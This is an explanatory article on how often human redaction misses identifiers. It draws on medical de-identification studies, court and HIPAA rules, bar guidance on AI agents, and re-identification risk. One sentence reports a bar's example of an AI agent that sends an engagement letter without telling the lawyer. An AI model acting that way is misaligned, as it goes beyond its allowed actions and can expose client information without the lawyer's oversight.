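# How often human redaction fails, and what that means for tasks given to AI agents

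## What redaction involves and why people do it before using an AI agent

Redaction means removing or hiding chosen passages of a document before sharing it. Lawyers redact court filings, and government agencies redact the records they release. In medicine it is usually called de-identification, which means removing the details that show who a record is about.

People now also redact documents before giving them to an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as file access, web search or email. Suppose a paralegal wants a chronology and the first draft of a letter from a 40-page client file. She reads through the file, removes the client's name, address and account numbers, and gives the rest to the agent. A clinic clerk might do the same with a patient's referral letters before asking for a summary. Both want the work done without letting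 anyone connect the text to the client or the patient.

### What an agent reads, and who else may see it

The redacted file is often only part of what the agent can read. The agent's task materials are everything it can open during the task: the instructions, attachments, connected files and stored memory from earlier work. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists email, messaging, document management, client files and calendars among the firm systems an agent might reach. A paralegal may carefully redact one file but leave the original in a folder that the agent can also open.

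The tool's provider receives the text. The State Bar of California warns that AI products often use what people enter for further training, and that vendors may share it with third parties or secure it poorly. The Oregon State Bar points out in *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) that a chatbot vendor often builds on other businesses' software, so client information can reach firms that the vendor's privacy policy does not cover. The agent's output can also expose information to the people who receive it. The Oregon bar gives the example of an agent that has the goal of signing up a client and sends an engagement letter without telling the lawyer. Such a letter could include an identifier that was left in the task materials.

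Redaction is appealing because it deals with all of these readers at once. If the redaction works, a name never reaches the provider, so it cannot leak from the provider's servers or turn up in an email. A contract or a security setting covers only part of the path the data takes.

### Four steps that fail separately

The paralegal has to find the sensitive items, decide which of them must go, delete those, and check the result.

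Finding means noticing every item, including the name in an email signature and the misspelled one on page 31. Deciding takes judgment, such as whether the client's job or the name of her employer has to be removed. Deleting is technical, because if the paralegal draws a black box over a name in a PDF, the name may remain in the text layer, the machine-readable characters stored in the file, where an agent can read it. Checking means looking through the finished file for anything that got through.

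Doing one step well does not make up for a mistake in another. The paralegal can find every name but cover them with boxes that leave the text in the file. She can also properly delete everything on her list but have left a revealing detail off it. If she checks her work only by rereading the page on screen, she will not see the hidden text, and she may well miss the same name again.

Deciding what to redact is harder than it looks. Most people know to remove direct identifiers, such as a full name or a Social Security number, which point to one person on their own. But quasi-identifiers, such as a town, an age or a rare job, can also identify someone, though only in combination with other details.

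### Scoring a redaction by hand

In an invented example, a clinic wants to remove names, phone numbers, record numbers, towns and exact dates from a five-line note. It is willing to leave in years and ordinary ages.

| Line | Must go | Clerk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Delgado, 47, attended on March 3, 2026. | Maria Delgado; March 3 | Maria Delgado; March 3 |
| She is the only large-animal vet in Harlow Creek. | Harlow Creek | nothing |
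| Phone 555-0142, record number 88213. | 555-0142; 88213 | 555-0142; 88213 |
| She takes levodopa for Parkinson's disease. | nothing | Parkinson's |
| Her husband, Tom Delgado, will collect the results. | Tom Delgado | nothing |

The middle column is the gold standard, the list of identifiers researchers use to score a person or a program. It has six items. The clerk found four, so her recall, the share of the items needing removal that she found, is 4/6, or 67%. She removed five things, of which four needed removing, so her precision is 4/5, or 80%. The fifth was "Parkinson's", which she mistook for a surname. Removing material that should have stayed is called over-redaction, and here it means that an agent summarizing the note no longer has the diagnosis.

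These figures depend on how items are counted. In *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008) counted each word as a separate term. By that method, "Maria Delgado" is two items, and the clerk found six of the ten items in the gold standard, which lowers her recall to 60%.

Someone also has to decide what goes in the gold standard. Here, nobody listed the patient's job, although "the only large-animal vet in Harlow Creek" identifies her to anyone who lives there. If the job were added as a seventh item, recall would fall to 57%, even though the clerk's work is the same. High recall therefore means that a reader found most of what the scorers listed, which may not be everything that identifies a person.

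### Per identifier, per document or per person

The clerk's result can be correctly described in three ways. She missed a third of the identifiers, she failed on one document out of one, and she exposed both of the people in it. Readers given only one of these descriptions could form very different ideas of how she did. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, note that evaluators may count every missed identifier, which they call a leak, or count the documents that contain at least one leak.

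If each miss is independent of the others, a reader with recall *r* removes all *n* identifiers from a document with probability *rⁿ*. At 95% recall and 20 identifiers, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so a 5% chance of missing each identifier becomes a 64% chance of missing at least one in the document.

Medical records add another layer, since one patient has many notes. The main collection that Neamatullah and colleagues used held 2,434 nursing notes on 163 patients, with 1,779 identifiers in all. They put the recall of a single human reader at 0.81. A reader performing at that level on this collection would:

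- miss about 338 identifiers, or 19% of them;
- leave an identifier in at most 338 notes, or 14% of them;
- leave an identifier somewhere in the records of roughly 90% of patients.

The last figure assumes that every patient has the average of about 11 identifiers and that misses are independent. Some patients have much longer records than others, and misses probably cluster, so the true share would be lower. Still, the same redaction work could have a failure rate of 14% or 90% depending on the unit, so a rate quoted without its unit is close to meaningless.

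A leak also differs from re-identification, which means working out who a person is from a text that was supposed to be anonymous. Ford and colleagues argue that one leaked date of birth or part of a name is usually not enough to identify someone. So a count of patients with leaks probably overstates how many of them a stranger could identify. The count also leaves out patients whose listed identifiers were all removed but who can still be identified from the rest of the text.

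### What the main rules require

US federal courts require redaction of only a few kinds of personal information. Under Rule 5.2 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a filing may include only the last four digits of a Social Security, taxpayer or financial account number, only the year of a person's birth, and only the initials of a minor. Individual courts can add requirements. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri also restricts the home addresses of people who are not parties to the case, and its local rule makes whoever files the document solely responsible for redacting it.

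The purpose is to limit identity theft and protect children. A filing that complies fully can still name every adult in it, so our paralegal could not treat it as anonymous.

The list may also change. In August 2026, the Judicial Conference of the United States proposed stricter versions of the civil and criminal rules in its *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026). Filers would have to remove every digit of a Social Security or taxpayer number, because even partial numbers are useful to identity thieves. They would also have to refer to minors by pseudonyms instead of initials, a change proposed after the Department of Justice explained that child-exploitation offenders sometimes track criminal filings to find their victims. The draft also makes explicit that the duty to redact covers exhibits and attachments. The last two changes would also apply in bankruptcy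 courts, where four digits could still appear. Comments are open until February 15, 2027, and the amendments could take effect no earlier than December 1, 2028. Leaving four digits visible in a civil filing, which complies with the current rules, would then count as a failure.

Medicine has a much longer list. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US law on medical privacy, offers a method called Safe Harbor, under which an organization removes 18 categories of information. In the version that Neamatullah and colleagues set out, they are:

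- names, places smaller than a state, all parts of dates except the year, and ages over 89;
- telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and internet protocol addresses;
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or license numbers;
- vehicle identifiers, device identifiers, and biometric identifiers such as fingerprints;
- any other unique number, code or characteristic, such as a photograph of the face.

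The final category requires more judgment than the others, which mostly require attention. A redactor has to decide, for example, whether being the only large-animal vet in town is a unique characteristic. Safe Harbor also requires that the organization have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the person, according to JD Supra's summary of *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), from the US health department (HHS). A clerk who lives in Harlow Creek would have trouble meeting that condition. The list also covers identifiers of relatives, employers and household members, so Tom Delgado's name has to be removed.

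HIPAA also lets an organization skip the list if a documented statistical analysis shows that the risk of identification is very small. HHS accepts that some risk remains under either method. Ford and colleagues explain that under British and European law, a record without its direct identifiers is still personal data. The law stops applying to it only when identifying anyone has become unlikely by any means reasonably likely to be used.

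### What lawyers hear from their regulators

A clinic clerk in the United States can work from the HIPAA list of identifiers. Lawyers have no equivalent list, because their duty of confidentiality covers anything about a case that could reasonably reveal the client. Bar associations have been considering how this duty applies to AI tools since at least 2023, and they have not agreed on one answer about anonymizing.

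Much of the earlier advice concerned what a lawyer types. According to NWSidebar's *New Alaska Ethics Opinion on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Alaska Bar Association's Ethics Opinion 2025-1 is broadly similar in scope to the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024). The Alaska opinion addresses the danger that a research prompt may be specific enough to reveal a client's confidences, even with no document attached. Under Washington State's WSBA *Advisory Opinion* 202505, which focuses more on the vendor, whether a lawyer may use a legal AI product often depends on the confidentiality terms in the contract.

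The Illinois ARDC, the state's attorney regulator, gives the most careful guidance on redaction. Under its guide, information is de-identified only if there is no reasonable likelihood that someone could use it to work out the client or the matter. Removing the direct identifiers is not enough. The regulator also warns that AI systems are so good at finding patterns that they may re-identify text that looks anonymous to a person. It encourages lawyers with sensitive matters to consider more formal methods, and cites the HHS guidance as an example.

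The 2026 documents cover agents in more detail. *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* (Dent, 2026) dates California's guidance to May. That guidance replaced a 2023 version and addresses agents at the request of the state's Supreme Court. Lawyers must keep confidential information out of any tool that poses material risks to it, unless the client gives informed consent. The guidance does not tell them to anonymize the information. They must also limit which firm systems an agent can reach and prevent it from sending client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. Oregon's February opinion similarly advises lawyers to approve an agent's autonomous actions.

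Ohio's Board of Professional Conduct, by contrast, published a guide telling lawyers to "always anonymize client information", whatever tool they use. The same guide tells them to use only secure tools when they disclose client-related information. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *Ohio's new ethics guide* (2026), which quotes the guide, objects that these are two different standards, and that if lawyers must always anonymize, the security of the tool hardly matters.

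That objection is a fair reading of the text, and a firm writing its own policy would want to know which standard applies. As practical advice, though, the two instructions conflict only if anonymizing reliably works. If lawyers sometimes miss things, a secure tool limits the damage, and the more often they miss things, the more they depend on the tool's security.

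## How many identifiers a careful reader misses

In the early 2000s, a group at MIT wanted to share intensive-care records with other researchers, and measured how well doctors could remove the identifiers by hand. The records were the nursing notes mentioned in the previous section, typed at the end of each shift with misspellings, missing punctuation and non-standard abbreviations. *Computer-Assisted De-Identification of Free Text in the MIMIC II Database* (Douglass, Clifford and colleagues, 2004) first reported the results, and *Computer-Assisted De-Identification of Free-text Nursing Notes* (Douglass, 2005) listed every reader's score. Neamatullah and colleagues described the finished collection in 2008. The group had added and dropped some notes by then, so the doctors had read a slightly different set from the 2,434 notes in the final version.

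Those 2,434 notes contain about 334,000 words, with an identifier roughly every 190 words. A third of the 1,779 identifiers are clinicians' names, and another 30% are dates or years. Hospitals and towns make up 21% and relatives' names 10%. Only 54 are patients' names. The researchers planted 211 of the identifiers in 99 notes they made deliberately difficult. Some of these notes include phrases like "Parkinson's tremor", in which a disease's name looks like a surname.

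### How the doctors worked

Eleven junior hospital doctors read the notes and marked each identifier they found by tapping it on a tablet. They had a written definition of an identifier, with examples. They were paid $50 an hour, with a $200 bonus for the best reader in each group of six. Three doctors independently read each quarter of the notes, making 12 readings in all, and one doctor took part twice.

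The doctors read about 18,000 words an hour, or 300 a minute. Those words contained about 90 identifiers, an average of one every 40 seconds. At that pace, our paralegal would finish her 40-page client file in about an hour. The whole exercise, including settling disagreements, took 56 hours and cost about $3,200.

To make the gold standard, the group pooled everything the three doctors had marked and ran a prototype program over the same notes to look for more. A fourth clinician settled the disagreements and confirmed the program's additions. The group then scored each doctor against the finished list, giving full credit for a name even if the doctor had marked only part of it. Douglass concedes that this may have been too lenient.

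### What they missed

The table shows recall for single doctors and for groups of two or three who combined everything they had marked. The last column uses the individual scores in Douglass's thesis to estimate what the combined recall would have been if the doctors' misses had been independent.

| Readers | Lowest | Average | Highest | Average if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.94 | n/a |
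| Two | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.967 |
| Three | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

The doctors rarely removed anything harmless. Their average precision was 0.98, so nearly all of their errors were misses.

The weakest reader missed 37% of the identifiers and the strongest missed 6%. Some of that gap could come from differences in the notes they read, but three doctors who read the same notes missed 30%, 23% and 6%. Because results varied this much among doctors with the same instructions and pay, the average miss rate of 19% is a poor guide to how any particular clerk or paralegal would do.

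Douglass noticed several things that help explain the misses. The fastest readers tended to miss the most. Doctors made more mistakes toward the end of a session, when they were tired and wanted to finish, and many skipped the breaks. People who tried the task in the lab said they mostly skimmed for names and dates. Notes typed entirely in capitals were harder. The software also contributed, because the first version made readers scroll through long notes, and some readers never saw the end. The group fixed this for the last six sessions.

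Dates were the most common miss. The doctors found most names and places, even misspelled ones, so patients' names probably got through less often than the 19% average. A clinic that mainly wants to hide who the patient is can be somewhat reassured by that, but less so if the remaining dates would let someone match the note to another record.

### Whether readers miss the same things

If each reader independently had an 81% chance of catching each identifier, two readers together would find 96.4% of them (1 − 0.19²) and three would find 99.3% (1 − 0.19³). The measured averages were lower, at 94% for two readers and 98% for three.

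The individual scores allow a better test, because they give an expected miss rate for each pair and group. If readers' misses were independent, the pairs would have jointly missed 3.3% of the identifiers on average, but they missed 5.9%. The groups of three would have missed 0.5%, but they missed 2.1%. All 12 pairs and all four groups of three did worse than independence predicts. Because the pairs overlap, this is only four groups' worth of evidence.

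An average doctor had a 19% chance of missing a given identifier. A second doctor missed about 31% of the identifiers that one doctor had missed, and a third missed about 35% of those that two had missed. If the misses had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 18% and 15%.

This is probably because some identifiers are hard for everyone to spot, such as a date in an odd format or a name at the bottom of a long note. The doctors may also have shared a view of what counted as an identifier that the fourth clinician did not accept. Either way, a second reader helps less than the simple calculation predicts, but adding one still cut the average miss rate from 19% to 6%. When the group tried a fourth reader on some of the notes, it saw no further benefit.

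Someone who rereads her own work would presumably miss more of the same identifiers again than a colleague would. We can't tell how many more from the MIT study, because nobody in it read the same notes twice.

### How the study's own software did

Neamatullah and colleagues also built a program. It looked words up in lists of names and places, matched patterns such as phone numbers, and checked for neighboring words such as "Dr." or "daughter". On the notes they had used to build it, its recall was 0.967, better than any single doctor's. It could process about 10 megabytes of text an hour on a desktop computer. Based on the size of a larger collection they processed, that is about 1.2 million words an hour, nearly 70 times the doctors' pace.

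The program's precision was 0.749, so about a quarter of what it removed was harmless. It often removed "MAE", nursing shorthand for "moving all extremities", which is also a first name. Its recall also depended heavily on the researchers' lists of the patients, the staff, and nearby towns and hospitals. Without those lists, recall fell to 0.834, barely above the average doctor's. Nearly all of the loss was in locations, where recall dropped from 0.97 to 0.37.

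The researchers then tried an early version of the program on 1,836 new notes. They had no gold standard for these, so they asked 14 people to read the output and mark any remaining identifiers, with a cash prize for whoever found the most. The reviewers found about 27 per 100,000 words. If the new notes had identifiers at the same rate as the old ones did before the planting, about 474 per 100,000 words, recall was 1 − 27/474, or 0.943.

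This estimate also relies on human readers. Each reviewer had about 130 notes, which works out to one reviewer per note. If the reviewers missed 19% of the remaining identifiers, the same share the doctors missed, the program left about 33 identifiers per 100,000 words and its recall was closer to 0.93. This correction is small, and the prize may have made these reviewers more careful. Neamatullah and colleagues thought the program was probably not accurate enough for public release of the records in any case, and they gave the records only to selected research groups that signed a data use agreement.

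### How many files come out clean

Someone giving a file to an agent mostly wants to know whether any identifiers are left in it. If misses are independent, the chance that none are left is *rⁿ*, the formula from the previous section, where *r* is recall and *n* is the number of identifiers in the original file.

The MIT patients averaged about ten identifiers each, not counting the planted ones. Many records have more. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* (Jonnagaddala, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports about 18 in the average Australian pathology report. *Improved de-identification of physician notes through integrative modeling* (McMurry, Fitch and colleagues, 2013) reports 39 identifying words in the average hospital discharge summary. The table gives the share of files at each length that would have no missed identifiers if recall stayed at the MIT averages.

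| Readers | Recall | 10 identifiers | 18 identifiers | 39 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 12% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| Two | 0.94 | 54% | 33% | 9% |
| Three | 0.98 | 82% | 70% | 45% |

The rows for two and three readers use measured recall, so they already reflect readers' tendency to miss the same identifiers. If the doctors had missed identifiers independently, two of them would have removed every identifier from 69% of the ten-identifier files instead of 54%. Reaching 95% would require recall of about 99.5%, which none of the groups of three achieved.

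The 12% figure for a single reader is probably too low because it treats every reader and every file as average, when both varied. If each of the 12 readings had covered an equal share of ten-identifier files, the weakest reader would have left 1% of them clean and the strongest 53%, for an average of 19%.

The figure rises more when identifiers are spread unevenly across files. If half the files had two identifiers and half had 18, the average would still be ten, but a reader with recall of 0.81 would catch every identifier in 34% of the files. Nearly all of those would be files with two identifiers.

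Misses also cluster within a file. A doctor who overlooks one date in an unusual format will often overlook the next, and a tired doctor may do badly on several notes in a row. In the most extreme case, every miss would fall in 19% of the files, and the other 81% would be clean. The share of MIT notes with no misses is somewhere between 12% and 81%, and probably much closer to 12%, given that even the best reader missed 6% of the identifiers.

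Clustering puts the same number of missed identifiers into fewer files, so each of those files reveals more about the person. For someone sending a single file, finding one missed identifier is a reason to expect others.

### Other readers on other records

Other groups have measured higher human recall than the MIT average. Deleger, Molnar and colleagues (2012), in *Large-scale evaluation of automated clinical note de-identification*, used 3,503 notes of more than 22 types from a children's hospital in Cincinnati. Two annotators marked every note independently, then agreed on a gold standard with their supervisor's guidance. The researchers then gave a random tenth of the notes to two people new to the project, whose recall was 92% and 95%.

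Their recall varied with the type of identifier:

| Type | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | 98% | 98% |
| Dates | 98% | 98% |
| Names | 95% | 98% |
| Locations | 94% | 83% |
| Hospitals and other organizations | 86% | 87% |
| Record and other ID numbers | 85% | 87% |
| Everything else | 66% | 81% |

Dates were among the easiest items to catch here, whereas the MIT doctors missed them more than anything else. ID numbers were surprisingly hard, considering that a record number can identify a single patient. Results were worst for the catch-all "other" category. The second reader found more of these items than the first but also removed far more harmless text, so less than half of what that reader marked as "other" belonged there.

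Deleger and colleagues also scored more strictly than the MIT group. They counted whole phrases, so a reader who marked half of one got no credit for it. The real difference between the two studies is therefore probably larger than the difference in their raw numbers. But the average note had about nine identifiers, and at these levels of recall, only about half to three-fifths of notes would have no missed identifiers according to the formula.

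Jonnagaddala and colleagues had two annotators independently mark 700 of their pathology reports. The annotators' recall was 94% and 98%. Stubbs and Uzuner, who prepared the records for the 2014 i2b2 de-identification contest, reported an average F1 score of 0.927 for their annotators. F1 combines recall and precision into one number, so recall can't be calculated from it alone, but a score that high rules out recall as low as that of the weakest MIT doctors.

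All of these readers worked on medical records. A paralegal reading contracts and correspondence might do better or worse, so the figures are only a rough guide to how many identifiers she would miss.

### Why messy notes are harder

The MIT readers had much less to find than the others did.

| Records | Identifiers per 1,000 words | Recall of single readers |
|---|---|---|
| MIT nursing notes | about 5 | 0.63 to 0.94 |
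| Cincinnati hospital notes | about 30 | 0.92 and 0.95 |
| Australian pathology reports | about 25 | 0.94 and 0.98 |

It is hard to stay alert for something that rarely appears. A doctor reading the nursing notes went through many blood pressures and drug doses before each identifier, and after an hour or two would have been tempted to skim. Someone reading a discharge summary like those that McMurry and colleagues used would meet an identifying word about every 13 words, so their attention would have much less chance to drift.

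Rarity is only one of the differences. Nursing notes are full of numbers that look like dates, and their spelling and capitalization give a reader little help. A reader knows where to look in a report that always puts the patient's name and record number under the same headings. The groups also used different scoring methods, and the MIT doctors worked in long paid sessions that they were eager to finish. Three sets of records are too few to show how much each difference contributed.

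A client file often mixes both kinds of text. The paralegal will probably do well on an intake form, where nearly every line contains something to remove. She is more likely to miss a neighbor's name that appears once in the middle of a long email about a boundary dispute. If she has done well on the form, she may overestimate how carefully she has read the rest.

Because identifiers are rare, agreement and accuracy measured by the word also look better than they should. In the MIT notes, someone who marked nothing would agree with the gold standard on about 99% of the words. In *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)* (2020), which describes a de-identification program, the first and second annotators agreed on more than 99.99% of words, yet the second found an average of 39 more identifying words in every 500 notes. If a vendor or colleague quotes only agreement or accuracy by the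 word, you still know very little about what identifying information was missed.

### When people write the answer key

Every figure in this section depends on a gold standard that people helped to make. If all of them overlooked a name, it is missing from the gold standard, and a reader's failure to find it isn't counted as a miss. The figures therefore usually understate how many identifiers readers miss.

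The MIT study shows the size of the effect, because its prototype program found about 2% of the identifiers after the doctors had missed them. Without the program, the list would have contained only what the three doctors found, so together they would have scored 100%, and a single doctor's average recall would have risen from 0.81 to 0.83. The program was crude, with recall of 0.85 and precision of 0.37, so it may have missed a few more. Douglass found and corrected further errors in the list when she replaced the real identifiers with invented ones.

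Identifiers that both annotators missed were more likely to go uncounted in the 700 pathology reports, because the gold standard there was the list the two had agreed on. In Cincinnati, Deleger and colleagues checked their software's apparent false alarms and found ten real identifiers that both annotators had missed. The set had 3,845 listed identifiers, so the correction would be well under 1%.

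The miss rate was higher in Bordeaux. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* (Dorémus, Russon and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of language models on 3,000 emergency-department notes. Two experts had read each note independently, and a third had settled their disagreements. The models found identifiers in 65 of the 2,066 notes the experts had marked as having none. The experts had correctly flagged about 935 notes, so they had missed at least 6.5% of the notes with identifiers. Emergency notes are short and most contain nothing to remove, and people again seem to do badly under those conditions.

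A gold standard can also be wrong because people disagree about what belongs in it. This seems to be a minor problem when the instructions are clear. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (2025), every disagreement between clinicians came from one of them not noticing a word. But the problem can be serious when guidelines are loose, as they were for three annotators in *De-identifying Swedish clinical text*, whose average agreement was just 0.65 on the F-score, a measure similar to F1. Most people who redact a file before giving it to an agent have no written guidelines.

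## Deciding what to remove, and what the remaining text still reveals

The MIT doctors had a written definition of an identifier, and they mostly erred by overlooking text that matched it. Our paralegal may notice that her client is the only pediatric surgeon in the county and still not know whether to remove that detail. A colleague might decide differently. Even if the two agree on every item, the remaining text may be enough for someone to work out who the client is.

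### How often law students agreed

*The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) reports in detail how much careful people disagree. Twelve law students at the University of Oslo went through 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which are public and often describe the applicant's life at length. For each judgment, the students were given the name of one person whose identity they had to hide. They had detailed guidelines, and they had all first practiced on the same cases and settled their disagreements. Software highlighted likely names, dates and numbers for them to correct. Each judgment took 22 minutes on average.

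The students marked every piece of personal information, then decided whether it was a direct identifier, a quasi-identifier or safe to leave. They had to imagine a motivated attacker who could look up anything normally found on the web, except the judgment itself. They masked about two-thirds of the 155,006 items they marked, and 94% of the masked items were quasi-identifiers.

More than one student worked on 274 of the judgments. On those, they made the same choice for 67% of the marked phrases. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so researchers often report kappa, which corrects for it:

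κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The students' kappa was 0.46, a little less than halfway from chance to complete agreement. This implies chance agreement of about 39%.

Part of the gap came from students marking slightly different stretches of text. If two phrases are treated as a match when they begin at the same character, agreement rises to 71% and kappa to 0.51. Even by this measure, students with the same training and instructions often disagreed.

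Some students were also stricter than others. On average they masked 67.9% of items, with a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points. In a typical judgment of about 70 items, a student one standard deviation above average would mask about 53, and a student one below would mask about 42. The students read different sets of cases, which may explain some of the difference.

The students masked 90% of dates and 93% of code numbers, so those decisions were fairly routine. They masked just under half of the demographic details, such as jobs, ages and diagnoses, and had to consider them case by case. In a judgment about a microbiologist's dismissal, for example, one student masked the microbiologist's name, year of birth, employer, profession, laboratory and town, but left the word "Director". Another student could reasonably have masked that word too, or have kept the profession once the laboratory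 and town were masked.

If removing either the town or the job is enough to hide someone's identity, two people can redact the same text differently and both be right. The benchmark therefore keeps each student's choices instead of merging them into one correct answer.

That is reassuring for a single document but less so for a client file. Suppose one paralegal removes the town from a letter but leaves the job, while another removes the job from an email but leaves the town. Each document may be safe on its own, but an agent that reads both has the town and the job. Any redaction job that several people share carries this risk. The Epstein files, a large US government release, also contain inconsistent redactions.

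### Reviewers of government records

Before UK government records go to a public archive, reviewers check them for information exempt from release, such as personal details or anything that could damage relations with another country. McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*, tested how well people do this on real government documents. Participants reviewed documents without help, with predictions from a mediocre classifier, and with predictions that were always right. An earlier paper on the experiment, *How Sensitivity Classification Effectiveness Impacts Reviewers*, describes batches of 20 documents, five of them sensitive.

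The researchers scored reviewers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sensitive documents they flagged and the share of harmless documents they cleared. Guessing scores about 0.5. Perfect predictions raised the reviewers' balanced accuracy by 60%. Since the maximum score is 1, their score without help was at most 1/1.6, or 0.625. A reviewer who cleared 80% of the harmless documents and flagged 45% of the sensitive ones would score 0.625.

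This is a poor result, but the study was small. Its reading-speed statistics suggest that it had eight participants. The correct answers presumably came from other reviewers, so a low score partly reflects disagreement about what is sensitive. Unaided participants also read documents they judged sensitive 40.5% more slowly than documents they judged harmless, which suggests that judging a document sensitive was harder.

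Lawyers disagree about as much when they sort documents for a lawsuit. *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence* (2025) cites work by Oard and Webber in which kappa ranged from 0.31 to 0.59. Those reviewers were judging whether documents were relevant, not whether they were sensitive. Agreement generally varied more from topic to topic than from reviewer to reviewer, so the question may matter more than who answers it. A paralegal told exactly what to hide, and from whom, would probably agree with her colleagues more often than one told to "anonymize" the file.

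Deciding what to remove is difficult in large part because the same detail can be harmless to one recipient and revealing to another. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that people who clean their prompts with a fixed list of words or categories get a false sense of safety. All 11 publicly available prompt-protection tools they examined were designed for general chatbot use rather than for a specialized field such as law or medicine. Someone who relies on one of these tools is letting developers who don't know her guess what matters in her file.

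### How four ordinary details identify one person

In another invented example, a clerk has removed every personal name and ID number from a clinic note. It now reads: "A high-school teacher from Millbrook with diabetes went into the hospital on March 3." Millbrook has 20,000 other adults. The table shows how many of them still fit the description as each detail is added, using made-up but plausible percentages.

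| Detail | Share of people it fits | Other adults who still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Millbrook | n/a | 20,000 |
| Teaches high school | 1 in 100 | 200 |
| Has diabetes | 1 in 20 | 10 |
| Went into the hospital on March 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |

The chance that anyone else fits all four is about 1%. This assumes that the details are unrelated, but people with diabetes go to the hospital more often than others. Even if diabetes made a hospital stay five times as likely, the chance would only be about 5%.

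A parent at the school might know where the teacher works and when she went into the hospital, but not that she has diabetes. Without that last detail, the expected number of other matches is 0.2, so there is about an 82% chance that she is the only person who fits. The parent would probably identify her correctly and then learn about her illness.

The same is largely true of real populations. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Sweeney's estimate that 87% of Americans could be uniquely identified by zip code, birth date and gender.

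A good list of what to remove helps a lot here. HIPAA's Safe Harbor would remove the town and the day, leaving only the state and the year. In a state with 5 million adults, the same shares give 50,000 high-school teachers, 2,500 of them with diabetes. If one in five of those were hospitalized during the year, 500 people would fit the note. The federal court rules would have left all four details in place.

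But suppose the note also mentions that she coached the girls' soccer team that won last year's state title. Anyone could find her name with one search. Safe Harbor's catch-all category covers this too, but the clerk has to realize that a friendly remark about soccer identifies the patient better than the town did.

### Why no list can guarantee anonymity

Allard, Béziaud and Gambs (2020) argue in *Online publication of court records* that, in general, a redactor who works from rules has to think of everything that could identify someone, while an attacker needs to find only one thing the redactor missed. The rules may omit a revealing combination of details, or they may cover it but the redactor doesn't recognize it in the text's wording.

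If 20 details remain in a file, they form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and more than a million combinations altogether. Nobody can check them all, and whether a given combination is dangerous depends on what the attacker already knows.

Allard and colleagues give examples from published French and Canadian rulings:

- A Paris court shortened the surnames of several Real Madrid players to initials. It left the club's name, and it left nicknames such as "Ronaldo".
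- A screenwriter complained that Coca-Cola had used his surname for a drink. The court replaced his surname with "X" but printed the name of the drink.
- A Canadian youth court replaced every name with a letter. The ruling still described the parents' children from other relationships and an aunt who might take one child in, so someone could compare the family tree with families on a social network.

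Anyone who reads the first two rulings carefully can fill in the names. The youth court case is less certain, because Allard and colleagues describe the attack without carrying it out.

Tables are easier to protect than free text because an expert can list the columns that might identify someone, then make their values less specific until every row matches several others in those columns. Sánchez and Batet (2014) point out in *C-sanitized* that free text has no such columns, so any combination of terms might identify the person. The sensitive fact itself, such as a teacher's diabetes, can be one of those terms.

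This argument refutes the claim that a redacted document is anonymous because everything on a required list has been removed. It doesn't establish how often people are identified, which depends on what attackers can do and whether they try.

### What an attacker needs besides the text

d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, treat the risk as the chance that someone attacks multiplied by the chance that the attack succeeds. To succeed, the attacker needs outside information about the person, enough time to search, and some way of confirming a guess. In a motivated intruder test, researchers measure the second chance by giving competent people the protected data and having them try to identify someone in it.

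Their own test used Google searches. The European Commission is requiring Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share search data with rival search engines. Alphabet must first remove account identifiers and times of day, drop queries that contain rare terms, and split each person's searches into groups of at most three related queries.

In October and November 2026, a team of six spent three weeks looking for named people in this data. They used public sources such as conference programs to build profiles of 98,501 people, and thought they had found 1,972 of them. Alphabet then checked these guesses against its account records. It found that 93 were right, which is 0.094% of the people targeted, and 1,118 were wrong. It couldn't confirm or rule out the remaining 761.

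An attacker without Alphabet's records would have 1,972 names and no reliable way to tell which 93 were correct. Reviewing the guesses by hand first helped somewhat, but only about 11% of the reviewed guesses were right. On the other hand, each correct match took about three hours of work, or roughly €105, and the researchers concede that this would not realistically deter anyone.

The success rate was well under 0.47%, the limit the researchers had set for acceptable risk. If every unsettled guess were correct, the rate would be 0.87%, above the limit, but they consider that assumption far too generous to the attackers. Alphabet paid for the study but had no part in designing it. The company had earlier reported identifying several people in less than two hours under a weaker draft of the rules, so a higher success rate would presumably have helped it more.

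We should be careful about applying this figure to a client file. Three searches say very little about a person compared with 40 pages of correspondence. The team also left out friends and relatives as targets, and didn't use paid services or contact anyone for information. Earlier tests, which d'Entremont and colleagues summarize, had very different results:

| Data | Attempts | Correct matches |
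|---|---|---|
| Clinical study report | 500 patients | none confirmed; six low-confidence guesses |
| UK Labour Force Survey | 50 people who had taken part | 6 from free sources; 12 with purchased data |
| UK Census 2021 results | 81 claims by 30 staff members | 40 |
| Google searches | 98,501 people | 93 |

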